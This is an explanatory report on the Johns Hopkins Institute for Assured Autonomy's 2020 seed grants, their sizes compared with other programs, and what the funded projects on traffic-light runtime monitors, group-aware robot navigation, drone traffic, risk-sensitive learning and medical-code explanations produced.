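# Internal research grants of the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy

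## How does the Institute for Assured Autonomy fund research at Johns Hopkins?

The Institute for Assured Autonomy (IAA), a research institute of Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, gives university money to Johns Hopkins researchers who work on making autonomous and AI systems safe, secure and reliable. Autonomous systems, such as delivery drones and self-driving cars, act without direct human control. Assured autonomy is the effort to show that such systems have those three qualities. IAA's best-documented grants date from 2020, when ten two-year projects began with a total of $6.5 million.

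Cara LaPointe, an engineer with a Navy background and one of IAA's first two directors, gave a fuller definition in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Five Good Questions*. For LaPointe, an assured system is safe and reliable, withstands attack, fits predictably into its surroundings, and is ethical and good for society. Each of these is difficult for a different reason. LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* that engineers often cannot explain what a learned model does or tell where it will stop working well. An attacker may need only a few harmless-looking changes to a stop sign to make a vehicle's software misread it. As drones, robots and driverless cars become common, they will operate among people and older equipment, where far more can go wrong.

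### The institute and its $30 million

Two parts of Johns Hopkins run IAA jointly: the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Laurel, Maryland, a large research laboratory for government work, and the Whiting School, the university's engineering school in Baltimore. Anton Dahbura, a computer scientist at the Whiting School, and John Forte, a former APL executive, came up with the idea for the institute, according to Johns Hopkins APL's October 2020 press release, *Johns Hopkins Institute Works to Assure the Nation’s AI and Autonomous Systems*. Dahbura led the institute with APL's LaPointe from the start. In May 2021 IAA gained an executive director, Jim Bellingham, who had spent three decades developing robotic submarines. Dahbura and LaPointe stayed on as directors, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*.

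Johns Hopkins committed $30 million in 2020 to establish the institute. LaPointe and colleagues describe this as an internal investment from the university president's office, so the first grants did not depend on a federal agency or a company. Neither they nor the press releases specify how the money would be divided or over what period it would be spent. Besides research grants, IAA planned conferences, teaching, help for researchers who wanted to turn their work into products, and "flagship" demonstrations that would test assurance tools in real settings such as hospitals and city streets.

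### The first round

IAA issued a call for proposals across Johns Hopkins and chose ten. David Silberberg, the institute's research director and an assistant program manager at APL, led the effort with the two co-directors. Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society* (2021) reports funding of $6.5 million over two years, starting in early 2020. According to the October 2020 release, the projects had been under way for six months, so work began in about April.

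That release also uses the term "seed-funding". A seed grant is a limited internal award for starting research. Researchers use it to get first results that they can show to larger outside funders.

The $6.5 million averages $650,000 per project, or $325,000 a year for each. The whole round equals about 22% of the $30 million. The announcements don't give the amount of any single award, and a team of four may have received much more than a team of two. The ten teams had 24 places for named investigators, so the yearly average was roughly $135,000 per place, which would also have had to pay for any students, engineers and equipment. The split between APL and the Whiting School is not public either.

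The announcements leave out who judged the proposals and by what criteria. They also leave out how many teams applied, so there is no way to work out a success rate.

LaPointe and colleagues sorted the ten projects under IAA's three pillars. Technology covers the reliability and security of the systems themselves. Ecosystem covers how those systems work alongside people, older equipment and one another. Policy and governance covers law, ethics, fairness and privacy.

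| Pillar | Project | Investigators | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Identifying Factors to Explain the Behavior of Deep Learning Systems | Anna Buczak (APL), Mark Dredze (Whiting) | Explanations of AI decisions that people can follow |
| Technology | Regression Analysis for Autonomy Performance Comparison | Marin Kobilarov (Whiting), Paul Stankiewicz (APL) | Catching new failures when software changes version |
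| Technology | Verified Assured Learning for Unmanned Embedded Systems (VALUES) | Greg Hager (Whiting), Marin Kobilarov (Whiting), Aurora Schmidt (APL) | Safety guarantees for unmanned vehicles that learn |
| Technology | Physical Domain Adversarial Machine Learning for Visual Object Recognition | Yinzhi Cao (Whiting), Philippe Burlina (APL), Alan Yuille (Whiting) | Image recognition that copes with patches and blocked views |
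| Technology | Risk-Sensitive Adversarial Learning for Autonomous Systems | Raman Arora (Whiting), Ryan Gardner (APL) | Risk in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding the results of its actions) |
| Ecosystem | Runtime Assurance of Distributed Intelligent Control Systems (RADICS) | Yair Amir (Whiting), Tamim Sookoor (APL) | A monitor that can take traffic control away from an AI |
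| Ecosystem | Assuring Autonomous Airspace Operations | Lanier Watkins (APL), Louis Whitcomb (Whiting) | Traffic management for low-flying drones |
| Policy and governance | Assured Autonomous Vehicle Policy | Johnathon Ehsani (Public Health), Tak Igusa (Whiting), Jeff Michael (Public Health), Joshua Mueller (APL) | A policy framework for self-driving vehicles |
| Policy and governance | Fairness and Privacy Attacks in AI for Health Care and Automotive Systems | Philippe Burlina (APL), Yinzhi Cao (Whiting) | Fair results and protection of private data |
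| Policy and governance | Socially Aware Robot Navigation in Human Environments | Chien-Ming Huang (Whiting), I-Jeng Wang (APL) | Indoor robots that respect social boundaries |

Every team includes researchers from both APL and the Whiting School. One team, working on policy for self-driving vehicles, also has two researchers from the Bloomberg School of Public Health. The call went out to the whole university, but the winning teams came almost entirely from the two bodies that run the institute. It is unclear from the announcements whether the rules required teams to include both. No investigator is affiliated with the School of Medicine, although health care was among the fields IAA hoped to serve.

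Twenty-one people hold the 24 places because Burlina, Cao and Kobilarov each appear twice. Half of the projects are listed under technology. The pillars match the projects' content only loosely. For example, the robot navigation project is listed under policy and governance, although much of its work was building and programming robots. LaPointe and colleagues acknowledge that solutions may cross the categories.

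### How large are these grants?

An average of $650,000 is high for a seed grant, but it is hard to compare directly with other programs because some funders publish a maximum for each team and others publish a total for the funding round.

The university's closest general program is the Discovery Awards, which have funded new collaborations between its schools and affiliates since 2015. The maximum award per team was $100,000 for the January 2022 deadline, according to the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health's *Internal Funding Opportunities (Archived)*. Johns Hopkins APL gave the same maximum for 2023, when 35 of 191 proposals won. By 2026 the maximum had risen to $150,000, and 40 of 324 proposals won, according to Johns Hopkins Hub's *40 collaborative research teams receive Johns Hopkins Discovery Awards* (2026). The average IAA project therefore received six and a half times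 the Discovery maximum for 2022 and 2023, and more than four times the 2026 maximum. Even if all 40 teams in 2026 received the maximum, their awards would total $6 million, which is $500,000 less than IAA gave to ten projects.

The public health school's list also shows the typical size of internal awards at Johns Hopkins at about that time. Most of the awards on it are capped at $100,000 or less. The only one with a stated maximum above $650,000 is a $1 million program on neurofibromatosis, a genetic disease, which was also open to researchers from outside the university. IAA's absence from the list means little, because the compilers warn that it may be incomplete and most of the entries concern health.

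SURPASS, a program that APL and the Whiting School launched in 2022, resembles IAA's first round much more. Each team has one leader from APL and one from the Whiting School, but the program funds ambitious technology of many kinds, from cheap hydrogen to brain scanning. In its second cycle, four teams shared about $3.75 million for 18 months of work, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Teams Poised to Create Transformative Technologies* (2024). Each team therefore received an average of about $940,000, or $625,000 a year, nearly twice IAA's yearly average.

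Johns Hopkins APL's *SURPASS Projects Tackle the ‘Beyond Possible’* (2026) reports funding of "up to $3.75 million" for the third cycle. The 2024 wording suggests that this is the total for the cycle, though the phrase could also be read as the amount for each team. If it is the total, the three winners, chosen from 31 submissions, would receive at most $1.25 million each on average.

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a group of four universities led by the University of Maryland and George Washington University, is a useful comparison from outside Johns Hopkins. It works on a related subject and also gives seed grants, but its funding is external, with $20 million in federal money from the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its second round, TRAILS gave $685,000 to five projects. In the third, it gave just over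 $750,000 to seven projects, in grants of $50,000 to $150,000 (TRAILS, 2025). In the fourth, in 2026, it gave just over $515,000 to five projects, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000.

The average grant in those rounds ranged from about $103,000 to $137,000. The three rounds together awarded about $1.95 million across 17 grants, less than a third of what IAA spent in its first round. Adjusting for inflation since 2020 would widen the gap.

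IAA described its awards as seed funding, but they were much closer in size to those of SURPASS. A TRAILS grant or a Discovery Award can pay for a pilot study. With $325,000 a year for two years, a team could plausibly build a testbed and run experiments on it, and several of the ten teams proposed to do that. The size of the awards is also a reason to expect more than preliminary results from each project.

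### Later rounds and the Challenge Grants

Less public information is available after the first round. When Bellingham's appointment was announced in May 2021, IAA was planning a public event that year where the ten teams would report their findings so far. The flagship demonstrations were also still being planned in 2021. No public list of awards has been found for the years between the first round and 2025, though IAA may have made some.

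A new name, the Challenge Grant, appears in 2025. On February 5 the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy (2025) posted on Bluesky about a Challenge Grant team led by Ariel Greenberg and Chien-Ming Huang. The team was studying what it would take for artificial agents to act with "prosocial intent", meaning the aim of helping others. Huang had been an investigator in the first round, on robot navigation. In a second post, on May 6, the institute referred to Challenge Grant "teams" that had "tackled existential challenges related to assurance and autonomy".

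There was therefore more than one team, and at least some of the work had been done by spring 2025. The posts don't give the number of teams, the size or length of the grants, or the date of a call for proposals. No public source shows whether Challenge Grants are larger or smaller than the 2020 awards, or how much of the $30 million remained by spring 2025.

### Tying a paper to a grant

The announcements describe what each team planned to do. To learn what the grants produced, readers have to find the researchers' papers and judge which papers belong to which grant.

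The best evidence that a paper came from an IAA grant is its funding acknowledgement, a note usually near the end where the authors name who paid for the work. If they name IAA, the institute supported the research. The note may not identify the project, so the paper's authors and subject must also match those of a funded project. For example, a paper on robots moving through crowds, with Huang or Wang among its authors and IAA in its acknowledgement, fits the navigation project.

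A researcher's name doesn't always show which grant funded a paper. Burlina and Cao worked together on two of the ten projects, one on patches that fool image recognition and the other on fairness in medical images, so only a paper's subject can show which project it belongs to. Kobilarov's two projects have to be told apart the same way. For Huang, the date matters too, because a recent paper on robots and people could come from the Challenge Grant. Wang won a Discovery Award in 2023 for research on overconfident AI models, so a paper by Wang that doesn't acknowledge IAA may have had other funding.

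Even a clear match between a paper and a grant doesn't show how much of the work IAA funded, because authors often thank several funders in one sentence and rarely specify who paid for which part. A paper that fits a project in authors and subject but doesn't acknowledge IAA is only a possible product of the grant. Publication dates are also weak evidence for the first round, since work that ended in 2022 could easily be published a year or two later.

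## What did the grants for robots, vehicles, aircraft and traffic control produce?

Six of the ten first-round projects dealt with moving machines or the systems that direct them. Researchers on two of the six named IAA in papers with experimental results, one on a backup for AI-controlled traffic lights and the other on a robot that steers around people walking together. APL also credits IAA with funding early research on drone traffic. A published method for comparing software versions closely matches a fourth project but can't be traced to IAA funding. No results have been found for the other two projects, on unmanned vehicles that learn and on policy for self-driving cars.

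### Traffic lights with a backup controller

Runtime assurance means watching a system while it runs and switching to a safer controller when it nears failure. It suits AI controllers because more training may never remove all of a network's failures. The idea predates modern AI, and in some early systems the safe controller kept control until a person reset it.

The team on Runtime Assurance of Distributed Intelligent Control Systems (RADICS) wanted to return control to the AI automatically and detect problems sooner. Wheatman, Chen and colleagues described the design in *RADICS*, a 2021 workshop paper with IAA's name on its first page. The project's two investigators, Yair Amir and Tamim Sookoor, were co-authors.

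The team tried the design on simulated traffic lights, using two controllers. The AI controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for about a week, on traffic of 500 cars an hour at each of eight entry roads. In those conditions it moved cars about 10% faster than the safe controller, which changed the lights on a timer set so that a car would wait at most once at each intersection.

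Two monitors decided which controller was in charge. The "black-box" monitor tracked the average speed of all the cars and ignored how the AI worked. The "white-box" monitor was supposed to use the AI's internal workings to measure its confidence, so that the switch could happen before traffic slowed badly. The team built a simpler version that forecast traffic more than it measured confidence. Every ten seconds, it used the recent rate of cars entering to simulate the next 100 seconds and predict the average speed. Wheatman and colleagues planned better monitors, such as one that would measure how much a situation differs from those in training.

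The timer took over when either the current or the predicted average speed fell below 4 meters per second, about 9 miles per hour. The AI got control back only when both speeds were above 5 meters per second and at least 60 seconds had passed. Without the wait, the system could get stuck in a loop where the timer got traffic moving faster, the AI took over and slowed it again, and the timer had to take over again.

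The test used a two-by-two grid of intersections and lasted about 42 simulated minutes. For the first 17 minutes or so, traffic matched the AI's training. For the next five, one road still received 500 cars an hour but the other seven received only 100 each, which cut the total from 4,000 cars an hour to 1,200. Normal traffic then returned for 20 minutes. The team chose the lighter pattern because it had already found that the AI handled it badly, even though lighter traffic should be easier to manage.

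The table gives average speeds in meters per second, including a version with only the black-box monitor.

| Controller | Whole run | Normal traffic | Unusual traffic | Normal traffic again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer (safe controller) | 5.65 | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 |
| AI alone | 5.53 | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 |
| AI with black-box monitor | 5.76 | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| RADICS (both monitors) | 5.94 | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 |

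The AI alone was much faster than the timer at first but 42% slower in the unusual traffic. It recovered slowly and was the slowest over the whole run. RADICS was about 5% faster than the timer overall. In the unusual period it was slower, with an average speed of 5.06 against the timer's 5.90, because traffic had begun to slow before the switch. The forecast helped in that period. With only the black-box monitor, the average was 4.66 and control kept passing back and forth.

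RADICS's overall lead depends partly on how the team divided the run. Each period counts in proportion to its length, and only five of the 42 minutes were unusual. Frequent short disruptions would shrink the lead and could reverse it.

Wheatman and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary. They tested one small grid and one kind of disruption, and they reported no repeat runs. The forecasts would probably be less accurate on real streets, because the test used one simulation to predict another. The team judged safety by how fast cars moved and did not report on collisions.

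The design works only under two conditions. First, no single decision can be able to cause total failure. A badly timed light slows traffic gradually, which leaves time to recover, but one bad decision by a self-driving car can cause a crash. To prevent that, the safe controller would have to drive all the time, and the AI would add nothing. The team therefore thought the design probably wouldn't work for self-driving cars.

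The second condition is a known safe alternative. Where nobody can prove that a method is safe, the team would accept one already in use whose failures people tolerate. The combined system should then fail no more often than the existing one.

Johns Hopkins APL described the project's testbed as a simulated highway network, which is larger than the grid in the paper, but no results from a highway network have been found. Sookoor also co-wrote a two-page conference paper with Dementyeva, Hickert and colleagues (2022), *Runtime Assurance for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*. Its subject fits the grant, but no funding acknowledgement is known.

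### Robots that go around groups

*Learning a Group-Aware Policy for Robot Navigation* (Katyal, Gao and colleagues, 2020) is an equally clear match for the robot navigation project. It acknowledges only IAA as a funder, and both of the project's investigators, Chien-Ming Huang and I-Jeng Wang, were co-authors.

Most earlier navigation software treated pedestrians as separate obstacles, so a robot could avoid touching anyone and still cut between two friends in conversation. Researchers had found that up to 70% of pedestrians in one commercial area were in groups.

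The team used reinforcement learning to discourage this. During training, the software drew a boundary around each walking group, like a rubber band stretched around its members. The robot lost 0.25 points for each time step it spent within 0.6 meters of that boundary, and the same amount for colliding with a person. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal, so four time steps that close to a group canceled the reward. The robot also gained points for progress and lost some for passing uncomfortably close to a person.

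During training, the robot needed information about who belonged to which group. Afterwards, it no longer needed this and chose its path based on each person's position, velocity and size.

The team tested the robot in simulation, with people crossing a circle eight meters wide while the robot went through the middle. They ran 250 trials in each of four settings. They mainly compared the robot with SARL, a 2019 navigation program that models how people in a crowd affect one another but ignores groups. Each cell of the table lists the group-aware robot's result first and SARL's second.

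| Setting | Times the robot cut through a group | Collisions | Average seconds to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, one group | 15 vs. 143 | 9 vs. 11 | 8.92 vs. 8.24 |
| 5 people, 2.5 groups on average | 22 vs. 151 | 8 vs. 12 | 8.81 vs. 8.23 |
| 10 people, one group | 29 vs. 176 | 14 vs. 23 | 9.87 vs. 8.59 |
| 10 people, 4.9 groups on average | 20 vs. 258 | 9 vs. 10 | 10.21 vs. 8.72 |

In the last and most crowded setting, the group-aware robot cut through groups 20 times, while SARL did so 258 times. The group-aware robot took 17% longer because it went around groups. Over all 1,000 trials, it reached its goal 951 times and SARL 936 times.

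The robot lost points for crossings, so one would expect it to make fewer of them. The success rate is more informative, because the robot could have become so cautious that it often ran out of time. It failed to arrive within the 25-second limit in only nine of the 1,000 trials, compared with eight for SARL.

The pedestrians were also simulated, using a formula that drew them toward their goals and companions and pushed them away from obstacles. The team measured discomfort by distance, so we can't tell from the results whether real people would find the robot polite. Katyal and colleagues planned to compare the robot's paths with the way people walk around groups. They also noted that going around a group may be impossible in a narrow corridor.

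They then ran the software, without further training, on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Spot walked about six meters while people moved across its path in various formations. A motion-capture system tracked Spot and every person, and the team halved the robot's speed to allow for hardware limits. The demonstration showed that the software could steer a real machine, but it did not test whether a robot could locate people with its own sensors, as it would have to in the offices and hospitals the project was meant for.

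Roy and Rahman (2025), in *TAGA*, drew boundaries around groups as the Johns Hopkins method does, but objected that the method assumes a group's members are all walking in the same direction. It therefore doesn't suit people who are standing and talking. They also pointed out that the robot must be retrained for each new environment. Their own add-on works with existing navigation software. When a robot is about to cut through a group, the add-on moves it sideways for one step and then doesn't intervene for three seconds.

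In 500 simulated runs, the add-on raised the success rate of ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance method, from 73% to 81%. The success rate of a program that had already trained among groups barely changed, going from 83% to 82%. Roy and Rahman concluded that training with rewards for avoiding groups is better where retraining is practical. This supports the Johns Hopkins approach, though they did not test the Johns Hopkins software.

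One of their criticisms seems mistaken. They wrote that the earlier work treated entering a group as a failure that ends the run, like a collision. In the most crowded setting, SARL cut through groups 258 times in 250 trials and still reached its goal in 239 of them.

Roy and Rahman also described two other systems from 2025, GARN and SANG. GARN penalizes a robot for entering a group and rewards it for overtaking and cooperative passing. Katyal and colleagues had listed passing and following groups among the problems left to solve. GARN's developers tested it both in simulation and in the real world. SANG handles standing groups, which the Johns Hopkins robot was not trained for.

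### Drone traffic

Lanier Watkins and Louis Whitcomb led a project to simulate a traffic management system for drones flying below 400 feet and to check the algorithms that would run it. These algorithms would plan flights, avoid obstacles and identify drones that don't follow their assigned paths.

Johns Hopkins APL said in a press release that IAA had funded the initial research. The team presented it at a communications conference in June 2021. At that point, Watkins still saw a gap between the model and real airspace, where drones may leave their flight plans and GPS may give the wrong coordinates.

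*The Roles of Autonomy and Assurance in the Future of Uncrewed Aircraft*, a later study by Watkins, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), dealt with some of these problems. It added sensor errors and rogue drones, according to Magill's *Clearing the Skies* (2023), an article for the trade publication DroneLife. The team ran hundreds of thousands of randomly varied scenarios with three layers of protection. Flight planning and scheduling before takeoff kept drones apart, each drone's own software avoided collisions in the air, and a separate program estimated how risky the airspace was at each moment.

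Both advance planning and collision avoidance reduced collisions and offset the effects of rogue drones. Watkins told Magill that the algorithms "worked marvelously" in the scenarios the researchers examined. Magill's article doesn't give collision rates, so it's unclear from the article how large the benefit was. Earlier studies had found that autonomous traffic management could also delay missions. The researchers warned that some algorithms might have unknown ways of failing that would make them unfit for traffic control.

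The case for automation rests on a forecast of 65,000 drone takeoffs and landings an hour by 2035. Watkins argued that procedures relying on people could not keep up with so many flights. The Federal Aviation Administration's proposed plan depended heavily on human control. Watkins said that APL had already shared many of the findings with the agency, but Magill's account contains no evidence that the agency changed its plan.

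The 2023 study probably continued the IAA project, since Watkins and Whitcomb were both authors and the subject is the same. IAA's support is confirmed only for the initial research.

### Comparing software versions

A new version of software can fix one problem but introduce another, and engineers call a loss of performance between versions a regression. Marin Kobilarov and Paul Stankiewicz received an IAA grant to find regressions in autonomous systems. They then published a method for doing so in *Identifying Performance Regression Conditions for Testing & Evaluation of Autonomous Systems* (2021).

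Their method needs only the scores from simulated tests, so engineers don't have to examine the software's code. Because the two versions may have faced different tests, the method builds a statistical model of each version and predicts how it would have scored on the other's tests. It then groups the conditions in which the newer version seems to do worse and ranks the groups by how much worse. Engineers might learn, for example, that an update causes trouble only at certain speeds and distances.

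The researchers tried the method on artificial test data and navigation software for an unmanned boat. In the artificial data, about 1% to 2% of the predictions fell outside the method's ranges. Those ranges were meant to cover 95% of cases, so they were somewhat wider than necessary.

The paper's authors and subject match the grant exactly, but its public record lists a National Science Foundation award and doesn't mention IAA. The paper is therefore only a possible product of the grant.

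Choosing which tests to repeat after an update remains an open problem. In *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025) reviewed 122 studies that might help engineers make that choice. Most of the studies concerned ordinary software, and Jiang and colleagues found little research on systems built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used robotics framework. A small change to such a system can affect how it perceives, plans and moves, and correct behavior is often hard to define. Stankiewicz and Kobilarov worked on interpreting the scores after the tests have run.

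### Learning vehicles and self-driving policy

Verified Assured Learning for Unmanned Embedded Systems (VALUES) had perhaps the most ambitious technical aim of the six. Kobilarov, Aurora Schmidt and Greg Hager wanted to guarantee that unmanned vehicles would stay safe while they learned and adapted to new surroundings. Unlike RADICS, which relied on a backup that could take over from the AI, they planned a single architecture that would combine control with checks on the system's decisions. They intended to test it on unmanned vehicles.

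In the project on self-driving vehicles, four researchers started from the view that better technology would not be enough if the public distrusted it or the rules were poor. They planned to simulate traffic and policies in a Baltimore community and survey public opinion. They would use the results to develop a policy framework and simulation tools to show officials and residents the possible benefits and harms.

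No paper that acknowledges IAA has been found for either project. Papers may still exist, and the policy team may have published its work in another form, such as a report for officials.

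## What did the grants for machine learning and artificial agents produce?

The other four first-round projects dealt with the learning software itself: how it handles risk, whether people can follow its decisions, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether an altered or partly blocked image can fool it. Researchers on two of these projects, risk and explanation, published experiments and named IAA as a funder. The risk project's method clearly improved simulated robots. The explanation project showed that a simple model can partly mimic a complex one, but did not show whether doctors would find its explanations useful.

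### Learning from the worst attempts

Reinforcement learning normally aims for the highest average reward, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose one delivery robot earns 10 points on every trip, while another hurries, earning 20 points on nine trips out of ten but losing 80 on the tenth, when it hits someone. Both average 10 points, so ordinary training would not favor the careful robot.

Raman Arora and Ryan Gardner wanted learning systems to take account of such differences in settings like surgery and driving among pedestrians. Both co-wrote *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022), which changed the goal of training so that bad outcomes count for more. IAA is the only funder named in the paper.

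The method weights each outcome by its rank. Let p be the share of outcomes at or below a given reward. Ordinary training uses p as it is, while the team's main version replaces it with

w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and η sets the degree of pessimism, with zero giving ordinary training and negative values giving optimism. With η at 0.5, the team's usual choice, the worst tenth of the hurried robot's trips counts for about 22% of its score instead of 10%. This lowers its score from 10 to about −1.7, while the careful robot's score stays at 10.

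During training, the software collects 30 complete attempts at a task and sorts them by total reward. The attempts with the lowest rewards then have more influence on the next change to the robot's behavior. The rest of the procedure resembles Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

The approach grew out of cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people make risky choices, in which people value gains and losses differently and give extra weight to extreme outcomes. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues had already applied the theory to reinforcement learning in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The IAA project was meant to reflect human attitudes to risk, so a version of reinforcement learning that weighs outcomes as people do was the obvious candidate. Markowitz and colleagues tested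 this version against ordinary, optimistic and pessimistic training.

The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. Two kinds of robot each had three tasks, which made six environments. The tasks were to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among randomly placed obstacles. Each robot had 1,000 time steps to complete its task as often as it could, and it lost a small fixed amount of reward for mishaps such as pressing the wrong button. The table gives the average test reward in three of the environments. Each average covers five separately trained networks, with 1,000 test runs per network.

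| Training goal | Reaching goals | Pressing buttons | Pushing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (ordinary) | 15.6 | 11.5 | 4.1 |
| Human-like weighting | 15.2 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Optimistic | 11.0 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| Pessimistic | 17.9 | 16.7 | 9.3 |

Robots trained pessimistically earned a higher average reward than robots trained to maximize that average. Their average was 15% higher on the goal task, 45% higher on the button task, and more than twice as high on the pushing task. Human-like weighting made almost no difference.

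Markowitz and colleagues offered two reasons why pessimistic training helps. It keeps a robot trying varied actions for longer, so the robot is less likely to settle early on mediocre behavior. It also concentrates on whatever the robot currently does worst, then shifts to another weakness once that improves. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because a rival method called FOCOPS produced even more varied behavior and earned less reward.

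The team also compared pessimistic training with PPO and another standard algorithm, TRPO. With η at 0.5, pessimistic training earned more reward with fewer mishaps in five of the six environments. In the sixth, it needed a milder setting of 0.25. In further tests, the team capped mishaps at half the number caused by a robot trained without the penalties. At that level of mishaps, pessimistic training earned more reward than any competing method in all six environments. It ran 13% to 16% slower than PPO.

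These results are strong for simulated robots, but they do not guarantee safety. The cap applied to the average number of mishaps, so a single run could still exceed it. Designers also have to choose η, and if they set it too high, the robot learns too little from its good attempts. The original plan included game theory and an adversarial environment, but the robots in these tests faced random obstacles and no opponent.

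Others have continued this research. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the Johns Hopkins work and develops training methods for human-like goals. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) applies the theory to the mathematical models of decision-making that underlie reinforcement learning.

### Explaining medical codes

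According to Johns Hopkins APL, Anna Buczak and Mark Dredze planned to explain a deep-learning system's decisions in three ways: looking for causal links between inputs and decisions, generating rules that account for the decisions, and selecting text that justifies them. Dredze and two colleagues pursued the text approach in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2022), which acknowledges IAA's support. The paper studies software that reads hospital discharge notes and assigns the standard diagnosis and procedure codes that most US health insurers require.

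Neural networks do this job best, but they have millions of parameters, and nobody can follow their calculations step by step. A good explanation has to be faithful (it reflects how the model behaves) and plausible (it makes sense to an expert). These aims can conflict, because an accurate account of a complicated calculation may mean nothing to a doctor.

The researchers trained a simple "student" model to copy the predictions of a complex "teacher" model, without using the correct codes. The student uses only which words a note contains, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. To explain a prediction, the software finds the four-word sequence with the highest average weight and shows it with five words on either side.

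The team used 47,724 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymized intensive-care records. Each summary could be assigned codes from a set of 8,922. The team trained a student model to copy each of three teacher models, then compared each student with a baseline, an equally simple model trained directly on the correct codes. The table shows the results for DR-CAML, a teacher that can also produce its own explanations. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses codes or adds wrong ones.

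| Measure | Baseline | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the teacher's predictions | 0.036 | 0.794 | – |
| F1 against the teacher's choice of codes | 0.353 | 0.416 | – |
| F1 against the correct codes | 0.271 | 0.326 | 0.536 |
| Share of its eight top-ranked codes that were correct | 54.1% | 48.3% | 70.1% |

The student ranked codes much as the teacher did but often assigned different ones, so it is a better guide to the teacher's general tendencies than to any one decision. With another teacher, HAN, the baseline matched the teacher's codes better than the student did, with an F1 of 0.511 against 0.454.

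Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggested that people who distrust complex models could use the student model instead, but they would lose a lot of accuracy.

The evidence on plausibility is weaker. In an earlier study, one clinician had rated explanations for 100 notes. The Johns Hopkins team had no new ratings from clinicians, so it trained a classifier to predict that clinician's ratings, and the classifier was right only 67% of the time. The classifier labeled 52 of the student's 99 explanations as informative, compared with 48 of DR-CAML's and 35 of the baseline's. After accounting for the classifier's errors, the team found the methods "essentially indistinguishable".

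The student picked passages similar to the teacher's in some cases but not in others. For a code meaning a foreign body in the airway, both picked nearly the same passage, about a mucus plug. For a depression code, the teacher's passage mentioned depression and a suicide attempt, while the student's mentioned only an evaluation by psychiatrists.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has objected to this whole family of methods, arguing that if we can't be certain an explanation is faithful, we can't know whether to trust the explanation or the model. Wood-Doughty and colleagues replied that their method at least measures faithfulness, and that users can check whether student and teacher agree on a prediction before relying on the explanation. That check helps, but two models can make the same prediction for different reasons.

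*DILA* (2024), a later study of another coding model, did put such questions to medical experts. The experts saw passages linked to one of the model's internal features and had to pick which of two sets of codes the model associated with that feature. They did better than chance. Some of their errors arose because both sets fitted the passages, and others because the model had associated the feature with the wrong codes.

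### Fairness and privacy

Philippe Burlina and Yinzhi Cao's project addressed two obstacles to using AI in medicine and cars. A diagnostic system may work less well for groups that are rare in its training data, and the data may expose private information. They planned to generate realistic medical images of underrepresented patients to make the systems fairer, and to remove sensitive information from datasets while keeping the data accurate enough to use.

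*TARA* (Paul, Hadzic and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Burlina's group, shows how the fairness methods can work, but it has no funding acknowledgement, so it can't count as a result of the grant. The researchers trained a classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the retina. They deliberately left out all images that their color measure classed as coming from darker-skinned people with the disease. One part of their method filled the gap with synthetic images. Another part used a second network to predict skin tone from the classifier's internal data and penalized the classifier whenever the prediction was good.

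On a test set balanced by race, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 78.8%, and the gap between Black and White patients fell from 10.5 percentage points to 0.5. But the set had only 400 images, and the margin of error on each gap was at least 8 points. On a larger set of 2,400 images, balanced by measured skin tone, the gap was already small and fell from 3.5 points to 0.2. Accuracy rose by a similar amount on both sets, so the accuracy gain is better supported than the reduction in the gap.

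The method did less well on photographs of celebrities, where the software had to judge age. The gap between men and women shrank from 21.7 points to 11.8. Setting a different decision threshold for each sex cut it to 0.7, but that requires examples from the missing group, which the researchers had assumed were unavailable.

*Deep Learning for Ophthalmology* (2025), a review of the field, still identifies bias in eye diagnosis as a central problem for future research. It calls for algorithms that detect and reduce bias, and for training data from more regions, ethnic groups and clinics.

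### Altered and blocked images

Burlina and Cao also worked with Alan Yuille on image recognition failures that occur when something covers part of the view. The obstruction may be a patch an attacker designed to make the software misidentify the object, or it may be accidental, such as a branch in front of a road sign. Much of the object is still visible in both cases, so software that can recognize it from the visible parts may be able to handle both.

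The team planned to find vulnerabilities in recognition systems and then make the systems more robust, for use in transport, medicine and "smart" cities. Johns Hopkins APL's announcement describes these aims but gives no results, so it doesn't show whether the team's defense worked or how much it might have reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

### Agents with prosocial intent

The Challenge Grant project led by Ariel Greenberg and Chien-Ming Huang dealt with agents that would actively help people as well as prevent errors, since a robot can avoid every collision and still ignore a person who needs help.

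The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy described the work as research on "ethical intervention policies", which are rules for when an agent should step in. The institute said a central difficulty for partly autonomous machines that work alongside people is recognizing when they can't handle a situation. For example, a home robot might see someone reach for what looks like the wrong medicine. It could warn the person, call for help or do nothing, and the right choice depends partly on how likely the robot is to be mistaken.

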